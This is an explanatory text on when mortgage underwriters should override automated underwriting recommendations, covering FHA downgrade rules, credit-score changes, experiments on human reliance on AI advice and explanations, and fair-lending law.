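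The hospital's closure is a different ground for overriding the system, because it is a relevant fact that the model never received. The application has no field for whether an employer is about to close. The number of such facts that staff discover depends on what they review. *Should credit checks be automated?* (Wang, 2014) describes a Chinese lender whose loan officers read references and notes, and even looked at photographs, before choosing a loan amount. An American mortgage underwriter works from a narrower file, and a photograph of the applicant would be a legal risk.

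Missing facts can also favour the applicant. A credit report shows late payments but not the reason for them. FHA's *Manual Underwriting of the Borrower* (2016), a training module for lenders, lets an underwriter excuse a period of late payments caused by a life-changing event that was beyond the borrower's control and will probably not recur. The death or serious illness of a wage earner counts, but divorce does not. A letter from the borrower is not enough without documents that match the dates and types of missed payment on the credit report. This is a sensible standard for any override based on a missing fact, because a second underwriter could then check the reasoning.

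A case can also fall outside the model's scope. DU labels some such cases Out of Scope, but a system may return an ordinary recommendation for a borrower who resembles almost no one in its data, such as the musician who lives on royalties. As with a thin credit file, this is a reason to gather other evidence rather than to refuse. For a borrower with no credit score, FHA asks the lender to build a credit history from three sources, including at least one of rent, telephone or utility payments. The others can include insurance premiums, school tuition or 12 months of regular saving.

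An underwriter who sees signs of fraud should stop the file rather than just correct it. Suppose the hospital's number on the nurse's employment letter turns out to be her brother's mobile phone. Entering a lower income and rerunning the file would be a mistake, because someone who forged one document may have forged others, and DU would be assessing bank balances that nobody can rely on. There may also be an innocent explanation, so the underwriter should have someone confirm the job with the hospital, using a number found independently.

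Finally, if a rule forbids the recommended result, the probability of default does not matter. A borrower who lost a house to foreclosure 30 months ago may now be a good risk, but FHA generally will not insure a new loan until three years have passed. According to HUD's page on the TOTAL model, *TOTAL Scorecard*, FHA bars lenders from approving or refusing an applicant solely on the model's assessment.

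A hunch is different because nobody else can check it, and it is an easy way for prejudice to enter a decision. If the underwriter thinks the nurse sounded evasive on the phone, she can reasonably recheck the documents. If she finds that the listed employer is false, that is her ground for overriding the system. If she finds nothing, she should follow the recommendation.

It is harder to resist overriding the model because of a fact it has already counted, since the fact is true and seems like a good reason. Suppose DU approves a borrower with a DTI of 48%, and an underwriter refuses him because 48% is high. DU had already counted the 48% and approved him because other factors in the file offset it, so the underwriter has counted his debts twice.

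There are signs that professionals do this. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) examined commercial loans for which a scorecard gave each company a preliminary risk rating and a manager then set the final one, sometimes several notches away. An algorithm predicted the final ratings with more than 95% accuracy, helped in part by financial figures that the scorecard had already used. This suggests that the managers gave those figures extra weight. The extra weight may have been justified, and the study can't rule that out because it measured agreement with the managers rather than defaults. Managers also judged things such as the quality of a company's leadership, which have no real equivalent in a mortgage file.

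### How strong a new fact has to be

Even a true and relevant fact may be too weak to change the decision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how strong it has to be. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds of default = old odds × (share of defaulters with the fact / share of repayers with the fact).

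Suppose the model predicts a 3% risk of default and the lender's cutoff is 6%. The predicted odds of default are 3/97, or 0.031, and the odds at the cutoff are 6/94, or 0.064, which is about 2.1 times as high. A new fact therefore justifies a refusal only if it is more than about 2.1 times as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay.

The same calculation can be done by counting borrowers. Of 10,000 people with a 3% risk, 300 default and 9,700 repay. If the fact is true of 20% of the defaulters and 10% of the repayers, it applies to 60 defaulters and 970 repayers. The risk in that group is 60/1,030, or 5.8%, so the lender should still approve. If the fact is instead true of 30% of the defaulters, the risk is 90/1,060, or 8.5%, and the lender should refuse.

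The required strength depends heavily on the starting prediction:

| Predicted risk of default | How many times as common among defaulters the fact must be to reach 6% |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.7 |
| 1% | 6.3 |
| 3% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 1.2 |

The same method applies when the model recommends refusal. If it predicts an 8% risk, a favourable fact has to be about 1.4 times as common among repayers as among defaulters to bring the risk down to 6%.

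The underwriter must compare borrowers to whom the model gave the same prediction, so facts the model has already counted carry little weight. Even if high DTIs are twice as common among defaulters as among other borrowers, a borrower with a high DTI and a 3% prediction has strengths that offset his debts. If the model is well calibrated for people like him, 3% of them default, and his DTI is no reason to raise the estimate. Related facts also overlap, so if the nurse's hospital is closing and has already cut her shifts, the underwriter cannot multiply the two effects as if they were independent.

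Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of defaulters and 2% of repayers worked for an employer that had announced it was closing. The nurse's risk would then rise from 3% to 13%, well past the cutoff. A signed offer from another hospital would reverse most of that increase.

An underwriter can seldom do this calculation with real numbers, because DU does not show her a probability and lenders rarely know how common a given fact is among their defaulters. The cutoff is also uncertain. If a default costs more, the cutoff is 4.2% and the fact would need to be only 1.4 times as common. The method is still useful for ruling out weak reasons. If a file is strong on credit, savings and down payment, a month between jobs four years ago will not outweigh the approval, but the loss of the borrower's only income could.

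### When FHA requires a downgrade

In some cases, FHA requires the lender to downgrade the file, which means setting aside TOTAL's Accept and underwriting the loan manually. The training module gives the triggers as of June 2016, and they mostly correspond to the grounds above.

| Trigger for a downgrade | Ground |
|---|---|
| The file contains information that TOTAL cannot take in or evaluate | Missing fact, or a case outside the model's scope |
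| Other information, not considered in the recommendation, affects whether FHA can insure the loan | Missing fact |
| The borrower disputes derogatory credit accounts totalling $1,000 or more | Possible wrong input |
| The borrower has mortgage debt that the application did not disclose | Wrong input, possibly fraud |
| Business income fell by more than 20% over the period analysed | Missing fact |
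| The borrower lost a home through foreclosure, a short sale or a deed-in-lieu within the past three years | Rule |
| A court discharged the borrower's bankruptcy within the past two years | Rule |
| The borrower's record of mortgage payments fails FHA's standard | Rule |

In a short sale, the owner sells the house for less than the debt, while a deed-in-lieu hands it to the lender to avoid foreclosure. FHA counts the years back from the date it assigns the loan a case number, near the start of the application. HUD's page on TOTAL still refers lenders to the handbook for downgrades, so an underwriter should check the thresholds in the current edition.

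A lender can check some triggers with arithmetic alone. If a self-employed plumber's income fell from $80,000 to $62,000, the drop is 22.5% and his lender must downgrade the file. If it fell to $65,000, the drop is 19% and this trigger does not apply. The trigger for other information that affects insurability depends on the underwriter recognising what matters. It resembles Meehl's broken leg, except that FHA requires the underwriter to act. The US Department of Agriculture, which guarantees rural mortgages, has similar guidance for cases where a lender knows of derogatory or contradictory information that was missing from the data it submitted, or finds an error in those data (USDA, 2024).

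An underwriter can still approve a loan after a downgrade, but she has to reassess it under the manual rules. She looks first at housing payments, then at instalment debts such as car loans, and then at credit cards. She may treat the record as acceptable if the borrower had no late housing or instalment payments in the past 12 months and at most two that were 30 days late in the past 24. The rules are more lenient on credit cards, allowing up to two payments 60 days late in the past year but none 90 days late. If the record is worse than this, she has to determine whether the cause was disregard for debts, an inability to manage them or circumstances beyond the borrower's control. She also has to document her analysis.

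A borrower whose bankruptcy ended 18 months ago can therefore still get a loan if events outside his control caused it and he has since managed his money well, but TOTAL's Accept no longer counts in his favour. A professor interviewed in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) similarly recommends that lenders base routine decisions on the algorithm and have people exercise judgment within defined, auditable protocols. FHA's list is a fairly good example, though it covers only approvals that may be too generous, while every Refer goes to an underwriter.

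### Files scored by several credit models

FHA will soon have to deal with credit-scoring models that give different results. On October 8, 2026, it announced that lenders could use two newer credit scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, alongside the older Classic FICO for loans with case numbers assigned from January 1, 2027. A lender may submit one type of score or several, but it must use the same types for every borrower on the loan.

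According to Legal 500's *FHA Updates Credit Score Methodology To Accommodate FICO 10T And VantageScore 4.0* (2026), for each borrower and type of credit score, the lender takes the middle of three differing scores or the lower of two. It then uses the lowest of these results. Suppose an applicant has a Classic FICO score of 585 and a VantageScore of 575. If the lender submits both, her score is 575, which is below FHA's threshold of 580, so FHA will generally limit her loan to 90% of the home's value.

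A second reported rule is that TOTAL must return Accept under every type of score submitted, and a single Refer makes the final result a Refer. Blessing (2026), in *FHA lenders can use FICO 10T or VantageScore 4.0*, attributes this rule to HUD's preparation guide for lenders. It would fit FHA's treatment of scores, but the evidence for it is thin. The article carries a notice that it was produced with AI assistance, and Legal 500's detailed account of the October letter does not mention the rule. Lenders should confirm it in the guide before relying on it.

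If the report is right, submitting another score can make the result worse but never better. Suppose each of three scores would lead to a Refer on 10% of files. Then 10% of files would go to manual underwriting if the three scores led to a Refer on the same files, and 30% would if there were no overlap. Blessing also reports that lenders can have a type of score removed and submit the file again. A loan officer could then drop whichever score caused the Refer, and the rule would protect FHA much less than it appears to.

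An underwriter who receives a split result should look for the reason before deciding how much weight to give it. The newer scores use data on how a borrower's debts have changed over time and can include rent and utility payments. If only Classic FICO leads to a Refer, it may have missed years of rent paid on time. If only a newer score does, the borrower's card balances may have been climbing. On a manual review, the underwriter must also apply FHA's debt limits, which Blessing gives as 31% of income for housing and 43% for all debts when the borrower's score is below 580 or there is none. A borrower with the nurse's income and payments but a score of 570 would exceed the housing limit, with 33% of income going to housing.

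This problem does not arise in the same form with conventional loans, because DU's risk model does not use credit scores. Fannie Mae's *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026) made the newer score available to all its lenders in September and let those that were not ready keep using Classic FICO.

### Whether discretion has improved credit decisions

The car-loan experiment compared people with software, but a mortgage lender more often needs to know whether software and a person together do better than software alone. Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested this in *Machine + Man*, a randomised trial among lenders that used an outside company's credit model to assess small businesses. Lenders who could adjust the model's recommendation had better credit results afterwards than a control group who could not.

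The trial assigned discretion to lenders at random, which avoids the usual problem that lenders who allow overrides may differ in other ways. It is good evidence that people can add something to a model. But a company that lends to small businesses often deals with the same customers for years and learns things that are not in any model's data. Mortgage underwriters usually handle an applicant once and may never speak to that person. They also work under the detailed rules of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or FHA, which leave them less room to use what they know. The benefit in mortgages is probably smaller and would come mainly from files where the underwriter has found a fact that is missing from the data.

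*Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) studied consumer loans on LendingClub from 2007 to 2020. The platform's algorithm assigned interest rates, and staff then reviewed some of the borrowers, including some chosen at random. The study compared reviewed and unreviewed borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles and found that human review led to significantly higher interest rates. The reviewers' adjustments also helped predict default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate, so the reviewers had identified some risk that the algorithm missed.

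Another possible explanation is that the higher rates caused the defaults by making the loans harder to repay. Woo and colleagues tested this using a funding shock that hit LendingClub in 2016, and concluded that the adjustments mainly reflected the borrowers' existing risk. They also think some of the increases were precautionary, perhaps because reviewers feared blame for a default or distrusted the algorithm. If so, some borrowers paid more than their risk justified.

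The random selection makes this study more convincing than an ordinary comparison of reviewed and unreviewed loans, but LendingClub did not choose every borrower for review at random. Matching removes only the differences that the data record, so unrecorded reasons for review could still affect the comparison. Woo and colleagues believe that the reviewers interpreted the same information differently. If the reviewers also saw new documents, part of their advantage came from new facts, and their work was closer to a mortgage underwriter's.

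The study is weaker evidence for mortgages than the trial by Costello, Down and Mehta. LendingClub's loans were not secured by a house, and its reviewers influenced the interest rate, whereas a mortgage underwriter mostly decides whether to make the loan at all. Too much caution from an underwriter may therefore keep the borrower from buying the house, rather than just adding to the interest she pays.

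A lender could test its underwriters by choosing at random which approved files they may override. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the default rate from 3% to 2%, it would need about 3,800 loans in each group and several years of repayments, by which time Fannie Mae would probably have changed DU several times.

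## Relying too much and relying too little

A lender that waits for loans to default learns only slowly whether its underwriters' overrides were sound, and even then it can't tell from the results how an underwriter used the recommendation. Experiments can test this more directly because the researchers know the right answer for every file, control what each participant sees, and record whether the recommendation changes the participant's decision.

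### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. An underwriter who trusts Desktop Underwriter (DU) accepts the risk that it is wrong about the nurse. She relies on DU if she approves the loan because DU recommended it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. DU is trustworthy for files like the nurse's if its recommendations on them are usually right, whether or not the underwriter trusts it.

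An underwriter's trust in a system, the system's accuracy and her reliance on it often do not match. She may trust an extraction tool because its figures have matched hers for months, while the tool regularly misreads pay stubs from one payroll company. Another underwriter may have little trust in DU but follow it anyway because she has 12 files to finish by Friday. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. An underwriter can also trust an approval completely and still refuse the loan because her bank's own rules are stricter.

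People's reports of their own reliance are therefore only a rough guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' ratings of how far they relied on an AI system with how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A lender will not find out which recommendations its underwriters check by asking whether they trust DU.

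### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers usually ask people to decide alone, then show them the recommendation and let them decide again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures:

- Relative AI reliance = of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
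- Relative self-reliance = of the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Someone who always relied appropriately would score 100% on both.

Suppose a lender gives an underwriter named Ruth 100 old files, and its auditors have established the right decision for each. The software is right on 85, and Ruth's first decision is right on 75.

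| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth right at first | 65 files | 10 files |
| Ruth wrong at first | 20 files | 5 files |

On the 20 files where only the software was right, Ruth switches 15 times, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. On the 10 files where only she was right, she keeps her answer four times, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. She ends up right on 84 files (65 + 15 + 4), nine more than she got right alone but one fewer than the software.

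Her colleague Omar makes the same first decisions but is much better at telling when to switch. The table compares them with two people who start from the same decisions and then follow a fixed habit.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agrees with software | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 75% | 40% | 91 files | 84 files |
| Omar | 100% | 90% | 91 files | 94 files |
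| Always follows the software | 100% | 0% | 100 files | 85 files |
| Never changes a decision | 0% | 100% | 70 files | 75 files |

Ruth and Omar agree with the software equally often, yet Omar is right on 10 more files. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish them because it treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. It also includes 70 files on which they had reached the software's answer before seeing it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the advice. The switch fraction leaves out those 70 files, but it is still 70% (21 of 30) for both of them. A manager who rewarded agreement would rank an employee who always follows the software above Omar.

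Neither of the measures from Schemmer and colleagues uses the five files where Ruth and the software were both wrong. A file with a forged pay stub that neither detected would fall into this group. Many experiments define over-reliance more simply, as the share of all wrong recommendations that the person ends up matching. For Ruth this is 11 out of 15, or 73%, although she would have made five of those mistakes without any advice. Percentages from different studies are comparable only if the researchers defined over-reliance the same way.

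Both measures also give a wrong approval the same weight as a wrong refusal, though a default can cost a lender many times what it earns on a good loan. And both require the underwriter to make a first decision without the software. She normally opens a file that already contains DU's finding, so the lender's ordinary records show only whether she agreed with it.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

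Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. An underwriter may copy a misread income into her analysis, or overlook an undisclosed debt because DU issued no message about it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They found that people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it still outperformed a human forecaster.

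People are more likely to accept wrong advice when a task is difficult and they lack expertise in it, according to Raees and Papangelis. Research cited in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect under time pressure, when AI suggestions can speed up decisions but make them less accurate.

Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people also weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain by being right, so they are more careful about an email to their boss than about labelling the mood of a tweet. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is wrong and a thorough check takes 15 minutes. An underwriter who checks every file will spend 25 hours for each error she finds, even if she misses none. That may be worthwhile for the lender, which would bear the loss, but the underwriter has to find the time. After a month without an error, she may well start to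 skim, so a more accurate system can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

Algorithm aversion is more likely when people have a poor first impression of the system or are confident they can manage without it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people may also be less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. An underwriter who saw DU approve a fraudulent file in her first month could distrust its approvals for years. She might also accept DU's assessment of a debt ratio but resist its recommendation when the decision depends on a borrower's letter about missed payments.

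The same employee can rely too much on the system in some cases and too little in others. Ruth accepted six wrong recommendations and rejected five right ones, so telling her to trust the software more, or less, would correct some of her mistakes and add others.

### Loan experiments with explanations

Software developers often explain a system's recommendations to help people rely on them appropriately. An early test was Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019). People recruited online used a risk score to make predictions about loans and about defendants awaiting trial. In one version, they made a prediction, saw the score and could then update their answer. Participants did not adjust their reliance to how well the score performed.

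He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, used a similar two-step design to test explanations, including conversational ones ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). They recruited 306 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and had each judge ten loan applications. Each application listed 11 facts, such as income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. The software was right 70% of the time.

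Everyone made a first decision and then saw the software's recommendation. One group saw nothing more. Another could open a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including which facts had counted most and the smallest change that would reverse the recommendation. Two groups received the same kinds of explanation through a scripted chat, which directed one of the groups to the facts they had used in their first decision. The last group could question an assistant built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023.

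| Explanation | Agreement | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chat about the person's own reasons | 85% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 89% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

All four groups that received explanations agreed with the software more often and resisted wrong advice less often than the group that received none. Only the basic scripted chat increased how often people switched to correct advice by a statistically significant amount. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and on average people would have done better if they had always followed the software.

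The GPT-4 group was the worst at resisting wrong advice, although its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, against 22 for the group without explanations. Among the groups given explanations, it was also the worst at identifying which facts carried the most weight in the model. He and colleagues suggest that explanations gave people an illusion of understanding and that fluent conversation strengthened it.

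The exact percentages are uncertain because each person saw only a few wrong recommendations. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. But self-reliance fell sharply with every type of explanation, which is unlikely to have happened by chance.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, compared different styles of explanation. Their 288 Prolific participants rated their experience of loan approval at 1.8 out of 5 on average. After a practice round with feedback, each judged eight applications. Those who received advice saw it from the start, as an underwriter usually does. One group had no AI, another saw only the recommendation with the software's confidence and general accuracy, and four groups also saw an explanation:

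- Example-based: three similar past applicants and the software's prediction for each.
- Feature-based: how much each fact counted for or against the applicant.
- Rule-based: an if-then rule that led to the recommendation.
- Counterfactual: changes to the application that would have reversed the recommendation, such as a smaller loan.

Cau and Spano expected feature-based explanations to help most, but these did not significantly improve accuracy. Counterfactual explanations came closest, although participants found them harder to understand. Cau and Spano write in their abstract that counterfactuals enhanced accuracy, but in the main test the improvement missed the significance threshold they had set. Counterfactual explanations therefore need more testing before a lender has good reason to buy them.

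Examples can also improve one kind of reliance while harming the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with feature-based explanations alone. Relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain.

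### Displayed confidence

In Cau and Spano's clearest result, the odds that a participant agreed with the software were about 3.4 times as high when the confidence score on the screen was high (68 to 85 on a scale of 0 to 100) as when it was low (9 to 43). Participants also found the high-confidence files easier.

| Recommendation | Confidence | Correct? | Participants who followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
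| Approve | High | Yes | 90.4% |
| Refuse | High | Yes | 85.4% |
| Approve | High | No | 85.4% |
| Refuse | High | No | 72.9% |
| Approve | Low | No | 72.1% |
| Approve | Low | Yes | 71.2% |
| Approve | Low | Yes | 56.2% |
| Refuse | Low | Yes | 44.2% |

When the software was confident, the same share of people followed a wrong approval as a correct refusal. More than half went against a correct refusal that came with low confidence. Participants with AI advice were right about 52% of the time on average across the eight files. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right on five of the eight, or 62.5%.

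The confidence scores should not have had this much influence, because among these eight files the software was right on only two of the four high-confidence recommendations but on three of the four low-confidence ones. Cau and Spano deliberately included more wrong recommendations than one would expect from the software's general accuracy of 83%. They also tried to calibrate the underlying model, but the methods they tested did not help, so they used the original version.

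It is less certain that the confidence score itself persuaded people. Each file had only one score, and applications with high confidence scores may also have looked clear-cut to participants. Some of the 85.4% might have approved the bad loan without any advice. A better test would show the same file to different people with different scores.

A mortgage underwriter is more likely to see confidence scores in extraction tools and language-model assistants than in DU. If a tool shows 95% confidence that the nurse earns $10,000 a month at the clinic, the underwriter may be less inclined to open the pay stub, the one document that would expose an error.

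### Choosing which analysis to show

Li and colleagues tested whether a language model could help by commenting on another system's recommendation. In the first experiment, 134 Prolific participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another 150 predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. None of the study's tasks involved loans. GPT-4 commented on how each fact might have contributed to the recommendation. These comments were its own interpretation, because it had no access to how the other system had reached its recommendation.

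Showing people all the comments at once made no significant difference to their accuracy or reliance. Neither did showing the comments one at a time in random order.

For a second experiment, with 447 people on the income task and 397 on the reoffending task, Li and colleagues wrote a program to choose the comments. It worked in three steps:

1. Predict what the person would decide without help.
2. Combine that prediction with the AI recommendation to produce a target decision, which should be more accurate than either.
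3. Show the comments most likely to move the person towards the target, and stop when more comments would not help.

On both tasks, people who saw comments selected by the program over-relied on the AI significantly less than every other group that received AI advice. They were also more accurate than most of the comparison groups, but their under-reliance was not significantly lower than that of the other AI-assisted groups. On the income task, they saw about three comments per case, compared with almost five for people who saw comments in random order. A follow-up experiment that equalised the number of comments still found higher accuracy with the program, so the improvement came mainly from which comments people saw.

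The program worked largely by showing contrary evidence when the AI was wrong. On the income task, 51% of the selected comments supported the AI recommendation when it was correct, compared with 21% when it was wrong.

This is the most encouraging of the 2025 experiments, but a lender would struggle to copy it because the program needs a target decision that is more accurate than the recommendation. A lender that could reliably produce one might show that to the underwriter instead. Li and colleagues also warn that someone could use the method to manipulate people. If a lender set the target to "approve" whenever it was short of business, its underwriters would see mostly favourable comments and might not notice that anything was missing.

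### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

An explanation gives reasons for whatever recommendation the software produced. If an extraction tool misreads the nurse's $1,000 a month from the clinic as $10,000, an assistant might explain that her debts are low relative to her income and that a second job adds security. Both reasons make sense, and the first may accurately describe why the risk model approved her. But the explanation uses the same wrong figure as the recommendation, so it makes the mistake look better supported.

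*Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people can scrutinize an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. An underwriter who likes the nurse's file and then reads the assistant's fluent case for approval may feel that she has had a second opinion, even though the assistant only restated her own.

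Explanations can also raise a study's overall score without helping people spot errors. Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to follow any recommendation, and 80% of recommendations are right. Over 100 files, people will follow four more right recommendations and one more wrong one, a net gain of three correct decisions. Similarly, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on whether people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

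Fok and Weld reasonably argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation is useful to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. For example, anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it, even if finding the route would have taken much longer. In the nurse's case, the explanation "strong and stable income" gives the underwriter nothing to check, while "$10,000 a month, from the clinic's pay stub, page 2" directs her to the document that proves the figure wrong.

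The loan experiments are weak evidence about explanations that point to source documents, because participants saw only a short list of facts about each applicant and had no pay stub, bank statement or tax form to compare them with. They could question the software's judgment of risk but, unlike a mortgage underwriter, could not discover that an income was false. The experiments are still good evidence that explanations can persuade people to accept a bad risk judgment.

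Checkable explanations have limits too. An underwriter can verify the inputs to a prediction, but no document can prove whether the nurse will repay over the next 30 years. The underwriter also has to do the checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations reported relying on it more. Sceptical people may be more likely to look at the evidence, so this does not show that the evidence made them cautious. But the result is consistent with people reading explanations without testing them.

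### When a person and a system beat either alone

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It combines 370 results, each comparing people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

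People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23). Ruth's results illustrate both findings. She was right on 84 files with the software, more than the 75 she got right alone but fewer than the 85 the software got right alone.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with:

| Comparison with the better of the two alone | Hedges' *g* |
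|---|---|
| All tasks | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other open-ended content | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own answer, which is plausible, but their analysis does not test it directly.

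On average, neither explanations nor displayed confidence scores made a significant difference to the results. A particular explanation could still help with a particular task, since the results varied widely and much of the variation remained unexplained. Confidence scores may also change behaviour with little effect on overall accuracy, if they make people more likely to agree with both right and wrong advice.

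The meta-analysis gives a reason to doubt that a mortgage underwriter will improve a recommendation by weighing all the same facts again. The underwriter would be choosing between fixed options, and the software is probably better at that. But most of the experiments had both the person and the AI make the whole decision, with the person choosing last, so they are weaker evidence about an underwriter whose main job is to verify the file.

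Two later papers give no more reason for optimism about explanations. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) cite earlier studies in which people often failed to tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and say that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits. Raees and Papangelis, whose literature search ran to December 2025, found mixed results from attempts to improve appropriate reliance. Methods that made people think harder before accepting advice had some success, while example-based and feature-based explanations generally had no clear effect. Unlike Vaccaro and colleagues, they did not combine the results into an average effect.

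Few of these experiments tested people doing their own jobs. The three 2025 studies recruited all their participants from Prolific, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The meta-analysis included some doctors as well as students and online workers, and the type of participant made no significant difference overall. But an underwriter differs from a Prolific participant in ways that could make her rely on the system more or less. She knows what a normal file looks like, which should help her notice errors. She also sees the same system approve thousands of sound loans, which could make her less watchful than someone who uses it for ten files. And she may have to explain a bad loan to her employer, whereas participants in Cau and Spano's study stood to lose a bonus of 12 pence for each wrong answer.

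Vaccaro and colleagues propose giving the person and the AI separate parts of a task, so that each does what it is better at. In a mortgage office, the software could assess the risk while the underwriter checks whether the income, debts and property match the file. Only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. In those three, people and AI together did better on average than either alone (*g* = 0.22), but with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

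## Fair lending and the risks of discretion

Measures of reliance count right and wrong decisions but don't show which applicants those decisions favour. If Omar, who was right on 94 files out of 100, accepts a white applicant's short letter explaining missed payments but demands hospital records from a Black applicant, he is breaking the law, even if his accuracy stays the same.

A model can have the same fault. If race predicted default in a lender's records, even slightly, adding it to the model would make the predictions more accurate. As Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) explain in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, the Fair Housing Act has prohibited lenders from using race this way since 1968. The ban applies whether the lender acts from prejudice or relies on a real statistical pattern.

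### Treatment, impact and proxies

Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Omar's demand for hospital records is an example.

A lending rule creates disparate impact when it applies to everyone but disadvantages a protected group more than others, and the lender cannot justify it as a business necessity. Suppose a bank sets its own minimum credit score of 700 for government-backed loans. In the data that Bhutta and colleagues used, Black applicants averaged 685 and white applicants 726, so the rule would probably exclude a larger share of Black applicants. The bank could defend the rule by showing that it reduces defaults, though that defense is less convincing if the government bears most of the loss.

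A proxy variable is a fact that stands in for a protected characteristic. Neighbourhood is the usual example, and the main automated underwriting systems (AUS) are not allowed to use it to assess risk. An underwriter would be using a proxy if she asked for extra bank statements whenever the house was in a mostly Black part of town. A fact can correlate with race without being a proxy. For example, debt-to-income ratios (DTIs) differ between racial groups, but they also measure whether a borrower can afford the payments.

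An override can correct an unfair result as well as create one. Blattner and Nelson found that credit scores rank people with thin credit files less accurately, and minority applicants have such files more often. An underwriter who accepts 12 months of documented rent payments as evidence from anyone with a thin file assesses these applicants better without considering race.

### What federal law requires

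The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, according to the National Consumer Law Center's commentary *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement, and the CFPB proposed changing Regulation B in November 2025.

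The CFPB's final rule took effect on July 21, 2026. It states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), but adopted the rule as proposed. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the agency will no longer use disparate-impact statistics to identify discrimination under ECOA.

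Disparate treatment is still illegal. A new official comment, quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, also covers neutral criteria that function as proxies, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people based on a protected characteristic. On this reading, the bank with the minimum score of 700 would violate ECOA only if it meant the rule to have that effect. The change matters less for individual overrides, because an underwriter who gives one applicant a concession and refuses it to another because of race commits disparate treatment under both the old and new rules.

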